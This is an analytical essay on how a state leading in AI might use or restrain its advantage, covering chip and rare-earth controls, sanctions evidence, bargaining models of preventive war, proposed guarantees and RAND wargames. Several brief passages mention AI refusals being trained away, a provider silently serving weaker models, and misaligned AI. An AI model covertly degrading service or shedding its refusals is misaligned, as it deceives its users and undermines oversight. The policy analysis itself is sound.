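The closest precedent for withholding AI from an army at war is probably from March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and blocked its access to satellite images supplied through an American government programme. It reversed course on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Washington had also paused weapons deliveries, so the effect of losing the intelligence is hard to isolate.

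Access to the most capable models became an international issue in spring 2026, when Anthropic limited who could use Mythos. Other foreign banks and ministries needed the company's permission, even in countries allied with the United States. Britain had access through its AI Security Institute. The Atlantic Council reports that financial leaders and central bankers visiting Washington in April raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt. They had reason to worry, since a country whose banks cannot use the best model to look for flaws has to rely on others to report them.

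Anthropic presented this as a safety measure, but a government that controlled the list of approved users could demand concessions in return for access.

For now, a country that lost access to the best AI models could fall back on an open-weight model a few months behind them. Chinese companies publish many of these open-weight models, so Beijing has little leverage over their users either. Losing access would do much more harm if the leading models were years ahead of the open ones. The company running a closed model could also give some customers a weaker version without telling them.

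### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and the United States tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. China could still have bought much of the chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, but both countries introduced their own controls in 2023.

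The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule. The rule would have given 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries, and required licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. Even Poland and Switzerland would have faced caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

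US policy on chip sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In the summer it agreed to allow sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for those sales.

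By then Beijing itself was discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported in November 2025 that China had barred its biggest technology companies from acquiring Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from a peak of 95% to almost nothing. Trump was still refusing to let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips, the newest generation at the time.

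The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, since the best Chinese chips remain far behind Nvidia's. But they have not persuaded Beijing to abandon any major policy, and they have given it a strong reason to make chips at home.

### China's mineral controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and gallium. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Motors and missile guidance systems need these magnets. China also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, which is used in radio and power chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

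In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for new chip restrictions. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences and the United States would lift several recent export restrictions, including one on chip-design software.

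China went further that October. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* explains that even foreign companies in third countries would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths. The rule resembled the American controls on chips made abroad. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

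Both sides backed down after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of the month. China suspended the October rules for a year. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended export controls to subsidiaries half-owned by blacklisted companies.

In November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is on hold until 27 January, but exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military. American officials complain that China has not fully kept the promises it made in Busan.

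So the country behind in AI won concessions from the country ahead, including on chip-design technology. A lead in models gives limited protection to a state whose factories and weapons depend on its rival's minerals. New mines and refineries could change this, but Tom's Hardware judged in late 2025 that Western alternatives were probably years away from meaningful output.

### How often economic pressure works

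The most widely used data on sanctions come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several phases or goals, so the data contain 204 observations.

| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
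| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a state's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

They gave each result two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A partly achieved goal to which sanctions made a modest contribution therefore counts as a success (3 × 3 = 9), but a fully achieved goal to which sanctions contributed little does not (4 × 2 = 8).

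In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had reported 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the successes, or about 4% of all cases. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others. He found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, and he considered six not to be economic sanctions and three too unclear to judge.

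The two rates differ so much mainly because the studies counted success differently. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied to Pape that their study tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, while his tested whether they caused it. Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). If a state blockades an enemy and wins the war, Hufbauer's group can count the blockade as a success, but Pape would not. His 4% is the better guide to what a leading state could achieve through economic pressure alone, and their 34% to what it could achieve by combining that pressure with threats or force. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the academic consensus at about 40%, but that figure counts any "meaningful behavioral change" as a success, which is a looser test.

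Pape's count also leaves out much of what a leading state might do. He excludes trade wars, in which a state wants better commercial terms, and the Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* says the six cases he removed were trade disputes. He also excludes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival rather than change its policy. American chip controls are mostly economic warfare. They can work by keeping China short of computing power even if Beijing concedes nothing, so neither success rate is a good test of them.

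Economic pressure works best on friendly countries. Hufbauer and colleagues found that it succeeded 46% of the time when the two countries had been on cordial terms and 19% when they had been hostile. Friendly countries usually trade more with the sanctioning state and value the relationship, while hostile ones worry that giving in once will invite more demands. Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3% of its national output compared with 1.6% for failed ones. On this evidence, a state leading in AI would find it easier to push Denmark or South Korea into a modest concession than to make China give up anything it considers vital.

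### Why targets build substitutes

A customer that fears losing access has a reason to pay for an alternative in advance. If *p* is the yearly chance that the supplier cuts it off, *L* the loss if that happens and *k* the extra yearly cost of the alternative, switching is worthwhile when

*p·L > k*

Suppose a government would lose $10 billion if an American company withdrew its AI services, and a less efficient domestic system would cost an extra $300 million a year. The domestic system is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 3%. Each time the leading state cuts off a customer, the others have reason to raise their estimate of that chance, including those it never meant to threaten.

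A state can permanently lose its economic leverage by using it, even briefly. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which nearly put it out of business. Washington lifted the ban within months, but Farrell and Newman say the episode appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. By 2025 Chinese officials were turning away chips that Nvidia wanted to sell.

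Pape adds that nationalism often makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, and that rulers can shift the hardship onto groups that do not support them. Hufbauer's group recommends imposing sanctions at full strength from the start. The United States instead tightened its chip controls in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips and equipment.

But substitutes can take a long time to develop. China has spent heavily on its chip industry for more than a decade, and its factories still cannot match the best foreign ones. If AI progress is fast, a three-year delay might be all the leading state needs.

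The leading state would be hurt most by losing the allies it could pressure most easily. Farrell and Newman think America's Western European allies are the countries most likely to control important hubs or be able to build credible alternatives. If the Dutch government felt bullied over access to AI models, it could cooperate less on chipmaking machines.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

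A leading state might not need to threaten anyone if its economy became far larger than all the others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AGI could let a country's economy grow that large without the country attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

The simplest version has two economies growing at constant rates. If *s* is the leader's share of world output, and *g* and *h* are the yearly growth rates of the leader and of everyone else, then after *t* years

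*sₜ/(1 − sₜ) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ*

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If AI let it grow by 20% a year while other countries grew by 5%, it would pass half of world output in about 8 years and reach 90% in about 25. If copying American technology raised the other countries' growth to 15%, reaching those shares would take about 26 and 77 years. If the other countries grew by 5% for five years and then matched the American growth rate, the American share would stop rising at 39%.

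This assumes that the leader can keep growing at an extraordinary rate. China, the best recent example of rapid growth in a large economy, managed about 10% a year for three decades. The leader would also need enough minerals and machinery, and other states would have to not attack it or cut off its supplies. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

His own argument is that growth itself would accelerate. With AGI and capable robots, an economy could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. In his model, output *Y* follows

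*dY/dt = k·Y²*, so *Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t)*

Suppose the leader produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40 and trades only with itself, and *k* is 0.001. The leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%. After 15 years the leader produces 600 units and the others 100, so the leader's share of world output has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives infinite output less than two years later, so at best it describes growth for a limited period.

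In the same model, a leader that starts with less than half of world output, say 40 units out of 100, would be outgrown by the other countries if they traded together as a single economy of 60. Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output first. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He also thinks the United States might pass half alone, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying today's ratio of American to foreign output, about 1 to 3, by eight would give the United States 73% of world output.

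One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching a German factory to build better robots, but the robots and the experience of building them would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory might keep most of the profit. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to block many profitable sales.

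He thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, with today's chip controls as a first step. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's article expects much less copying. Once AI systems did all the research, the commenter argues, there would be no human experts to leak secrets or be replaced by spies. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

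Other countries could respond well before the leader reached 90%. They could trade more with one another, withhold minerals or chipmaking machines, or sabotage data centres. Allies might also hesitate to join a bloc that planned to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

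Stokes's point about conversion applies here too, since the leader would still have to turn its wealth into influence. But a state with 90% of world output could afford to buy a great deal of cooperation.

### Selling surveillance to other governments

A leading state can also win influence by helping foreign rulers stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on international sales of facial-recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, first circulated in 2023. They searched company websites and news reports with software, had people check the results, and found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals, 250, followed by the United States with 215.

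Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from Chinese suppliers, averaging 2.2 deals per country, compared with 0.8 with American suppliers. Strong democracies bought more from American suppliers, averaging 2.4 deals, compared with 1.6 with Chinese ones. China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, did not follow this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Local governments in China likewise bought more facial recognition after protests.

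Beraja and colleagues found that these purchases coincided with a decline in democratic institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline, because a ruler who is weakening the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan. The data also count deals but not their value, and they depend on companies announcing their sales. American firms might keep quiet about selling to dictators, though the results were similar without American exports.

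The study measures sales, so it doesn't show whether the buyers then did what Beijing wanted. Some might have, because a ruler who relies on a foreign system to track his opponents needs the supplier to repair and update it, and because the supplier may gather information through it, which would be another case of the panopticon effect. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it.

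But a buyer with several possible suppliers is harder to control, and companies from 36 countries were selling in this market. In a CNAS report, Stokes advises Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer alternatives that don't unnecessarily constrain other countries' choices. That advice is hard to combine with using American AI as leverage, because a government that fears being cut off by the United States has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier as well.

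## Could a leading state's promise of restraint be believed?

Even if the United States had no intention of using a decisive lead in AI to attack China, Chinese leaders could not be sure of that, and they might attack before it gained the lead, while they still had a good chance of winning. American leaders would face the same choice if China were ahead. To avoid such a war, the leading state has to convince its rival that it will not abuse its lead, but the larger the lead, the easier it would be to break that promise.

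### Why a rival might attack first

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a small bargaining model shows how it works. Two states divide a prize worth 100, and a war costs each of them 10. Today they are evenly matched, so each expects

*0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40*

from a war. Any peaceful split that gives both of them more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose AI would raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. The leader could then expect 80 from a war and would accept nothing less in a negotiation, so the rival would get at most 20. The rival can get 40 by fighting today, so it will fight if it is certain the lead is coming.

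The leader does not want this war, because it expects only 40 from fighting now and at least 80 if the rival waits. It would promise the rival an even split in return for peace. But once it had the lead, it could take 80, and no court could enforce the promise. The rival therefore attacks, even though both governments can understand the situation and prefer an even split to a war.

In reality the rival would be unsure whether the lead will arrive. Let *p* be the chance that it does, and suppose the rival expects 50 if it does not. Waiting is then worth at most

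*20p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 30p*

which is less than 40 once *p* exceeds one third.

The result depends heavily on how much damage a war would do. If each side suffered damage worth 20, fighting now would be worth 30 to the rival. The rival could also get up to 30 by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack even if the lead were certain. A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than that, which is the main reason to expect preventive war to be rare. But if the lead also removed the rival's nuclear deterrent, a later war would do the leader little damage. If the leader could then win with certainty and suffer no damage, the rival would expect to lose everything. The rival would therefore attack now if it thought the chance of the lead was above 40%, even if a war today would do each side 20 of damage. It might also attack if it thought it could keep the fighting limited, for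 instance to strikes on data centres.

### Promises that are costly to break

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries. It defines "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to. A leading state could therefore keep a promise of restraint and still spy on a rival, restrict the rival's trade or pressure it over a disputed reef.

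A statement that has no downside for the government making it is weak evidence of its intentions, because a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both make it. Patell and Guest consider four ways states can make their statements more believable by attaching a downside to them.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example | Problem for a leader in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies can hold against it | The gains from dominance may be much larger than the penalty |
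| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base in an ally's country | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping the promise | Assets that a third country holds | The deposit may have to be enormous |

In the bargaining model, sunk costs do not make a leader's promise of restraint more believable. A peaceful leader that would settle for an even split gains 10 by avoiding a war now, since it gets 50 instead of 40. An aggressive leader that plans to take 80 gains 40. The aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

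Tying hands can work only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Here the gain is 80 − 50 = 30. A penalty of 30 would make even an aggressive leader keep its word, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to arrange, because a state with a decisive advantage could escape most punishments. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but the leader might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to an adversary and the country profited. Financial penalties would also deter less if AI made the economy grow very fast, since a deposit that looked huge today could soon look trivial. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its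 promise, because ruling the world as a tyrant could be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt that this would be enough.

The other difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Elections and deaths bring in new leaders, and power can change the ones who stay. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Boris Yeltsin may have meant it, but twenty years later Vladimir Putin seized Crimea. Ukraine could not have predicted this by studying Yeltsin, and a rival would have the same trouble judging a president who might leave office before the country gained its AI lead.

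A state's past behaviour affects whether others believe its new promises. American attacks on Venezuela and Iran and threats over Greenland give Beijing reason to doubt Washington's assurances. Washington also has reason to doubt Beijing's, because China has put missiles on its artificial islands.

The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, a White House promise will not reassure them much while American companies keep building systems that could threaten China.

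### Giving up the ability to attack

A leading state could instead make itself unable to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the state might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other countries, even when its operator orders it to.

If the rival believed a perfect guarantee of this kind, it would have nothing to fear. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone could provide one:

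- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away.
- The rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and also confirm that no secret ones existed, which might require tracking most of the advanced chips in the leader's country.
- An AI that did only civilian research could still invent something with military uses.
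- A harmless system might help to build a successor without the same limits.

An inspector who learns enough about a model to confirm that it is harmless might also learn how to build one, so a leading state that wants to stay ahead will resist the inspections its rival most needs.

The US government could already take some weaker measures, such as asking AI companies to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. But the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 fighting for the opposite principle in its dispute with Anthropic. China would have little reason to trust a model's refusals if the American military was trying to remove them.

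Congress could also take back some control over war, though Patell and Guest point out that the wording would matter. An unsuccessful 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The president can also limit reports of some covert operations to eight senior members of Congress, so a secret attack might face very little opposition beforehand.

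Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals would place some American power outside American control. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could wait for an ordinary deposit to be returned and then attack, but escrow avoids this problem because it would never need the chips back. However, it would have to choose a host that could resist American pressure and that Americans would still trust with their most valuable hardware, and few countries, if any, would qualify.

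"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or only within a set area. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace would be easier to trust than one that must determine who started a war, because finding its own position is much simpler. These weapons would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with the rest.

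Under a third proposal, some of the leader's own assets, such as its military data centres, would shut down automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure against Iran in 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries punishing it, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the strongest state in the world. A false alarm, or a rival that faked one, could also disarm the leader during a crisis.

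Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to any of these ambitious measures today. They write only about the United States, and say that other countries would need adapted versions. China would find some of the measures harder to copy, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, and neither could credibly threaten to punish Xi for breaking a promise.

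### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest's case for restraint rests largely on the rival's doubts. A rival may be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy its adversaries. A promise can affect only the last of these beliefs, but a small change in that belief may be enough.

The rival in the bargaining model attacks once it puts the chance of losing its share above one third. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 70% chance that the leader would then abuse it. The combined chance is

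*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%*

which is just enough for war. If diplomacy and better oversight lower the last figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to 29%, and the rival waits. If it were already certain about the first two points, the leader would have to bring its fear of abuse below 33% by promises alone.

The promise also has to hold only until the rival catches up. A rival that expects to do so within three years has less reason to worry about changes of government. An escrow could cover such a period by returning the assets some years after the leader reached a certain level of AI.

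Uncertainty can also make the rival more afraid. Military planners often prepare for the worst case, and a rival that cannot see inside the leader's laboratories may overestimate their progress. The leader's assurances could add to the alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly announced rules for weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits of reassurance probably outweigh it. The leader might also learn too late that its promises had convinced no one.

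A believable promise could also slow the race to AGI by making second place less terrible. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Each country's payoff depends on whether it gets AGI first. The countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, even if both would be better off slowing down together.

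Suppose hurrying raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Its expected gain is *0.2 × (A − B)*, where *A* is the value of being first and *B* is the value of being behind. If *A* is 100 and *B* is 20, the gain is 16. If a promise of restraint raises *B* to 60, the gain falls to 8, and a country that puts the harm from the extra risk at 10 no longer hurries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation. Fear of the technology could therefore encourage some restraint even when countries don't trust each other's promises.

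### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage a leader's AI projects by hacking or bombing them, and think this threat can keep the peace. No state tries to gain a strategic monopoly under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, because each knows that others would stop it. Hendrycks later wrote with Adam Khoja that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

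The bargaining model gives some support to the prediction about sabotage. A rival that sees a 20% chance of a lead would not start a war, because waiting is worth 44 to it and fighting only 40. But if sabotage halved the chance to 10%, waiting would be worth 47. The rival would gain from sabotage if the downsides, including the danger of escalation, came to less than 3. So a rival should be willing to sabotage AI projects long before it would go to war over them.

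In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Mazarr argues that it would be hard to deter the leader by threatening sabotage. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which either government should attack. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Deterrence was stable then because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas this scheme would have both sides constantly preparing one.

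His objections are stronger against bombing than against hacking. A covert operation needs no clear threshold, and it might only have to reach one important project instead of hundreds of sites. But a delay caused by secret sabotage does not deter a government that fails to notice it, and a government that does notice may hide its research, which would leave its rival more frightened than before.

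Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate. He therefore recommends mutual pledges not to attack AI programmes, better intelligence gathering, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all a society that can withstand AI-related attacks. Much of this plan depends on gradual progress. An intelligence explosion could give the leader a large advantage before the rival could adapt, although Mazarr thinks his measures would still soften the effect.

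*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. The paper recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

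In the bargaining model, defences help prevent war by making the shift in power smaller. If they kept the leader's later chance of victory to 70% instead of 90%, the rival could get up to 40 by waiting, as much as by fighting now. It would then have no reason to attack, even if it were certain that the lead was coming and did not trust the leader at all. But the rival needs these defences itself. American defences would make Washington less worried about a Chinese lead, but Beijing would need its own to feel safe about an American one. To prevent a war, the United States might therefore have to tolerate Chinese submarines and missiles that it would otherwise try to counter.

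*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make states more or less willing to attack over AGI. Patell and Guest place the paper's estimate of the danger at the low end of the literature and that of Hendrycks's group at the high end. The estimates differ partly because of assumptions about what leaders will believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research implies that belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, which creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to know about AGI to prepare for it, but if they become convinced that it will decide the world's future, they have a stronger reason to attack.

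In a 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes urges the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations or military force could stop China from reaching AGI first. The options include preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Officials would have to work out which buildings to hit, with which weapons, and how likely the strikes would be to start a general war. Stokes advises studying such strikes, not carrying them out, and his advice applies to a situation in which the United States fears falling behind. But Chinese officials can read the report too, and it gives them a reason to hide or protect their data centres.

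Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The attacks are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but weaker evidence that anyone would dare to strike them in China or the United States, because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain could threaten nuclear retaliation.

### What RAND's games can show

No government has faced a decision about a decisive AI lead, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior officials who advise an American president on national security. A facilitator acting as national security adviser presents a crisis, and the players discuss responses and make a recommendation. Girven, who writes about the project for RAND, sees the games as a way to bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative field. The series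 covers several kinds of crisis, including one called "Cyber Surprise".

The exercise closest to the bargaining model is "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times and describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

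Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response than those who didn't, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter Chinese progress. Those who worried more about AI endangering humanity were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

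Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claim was true and whether AGI gave its owner a durable lead. In the bargaining model, this would improve the estimate of *p*. Better information could prevent a war over an exaggerated claim, but it could also convince a rival that a real lead was coming.

In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) recruited 119 participants over ten exercises for "Viral Uplift", a game about the release of an AI-generated virus. The players included senior government officials, so they were well placed to imagine how Washington might react. But officials in a game know that nobody will die if they are wrong. They have a few hours to think and don't have to answer to angry allies or voters.

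Six runs are also too few to estimate how likely a particular decision is. Even if every group had rejected an attack, the real rate at which such groups would choose one could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The runs are most useful for showing which beliefs divide people given the same information.

In "Two Moonshots", players reacted to events that the designers had written in advance. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 cyber exercise with an active opponent. Members of Congress from both parties played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent can respond to American moves, but its training material comes from a period when China did not face a decisive American lead, so it may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they thought one was months away. To test whether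 an American promise of restraint would work, researchers would need to present different versions of it to people who know how Chinese leaders make decisions and see which, if any, made them less inclined to attack.
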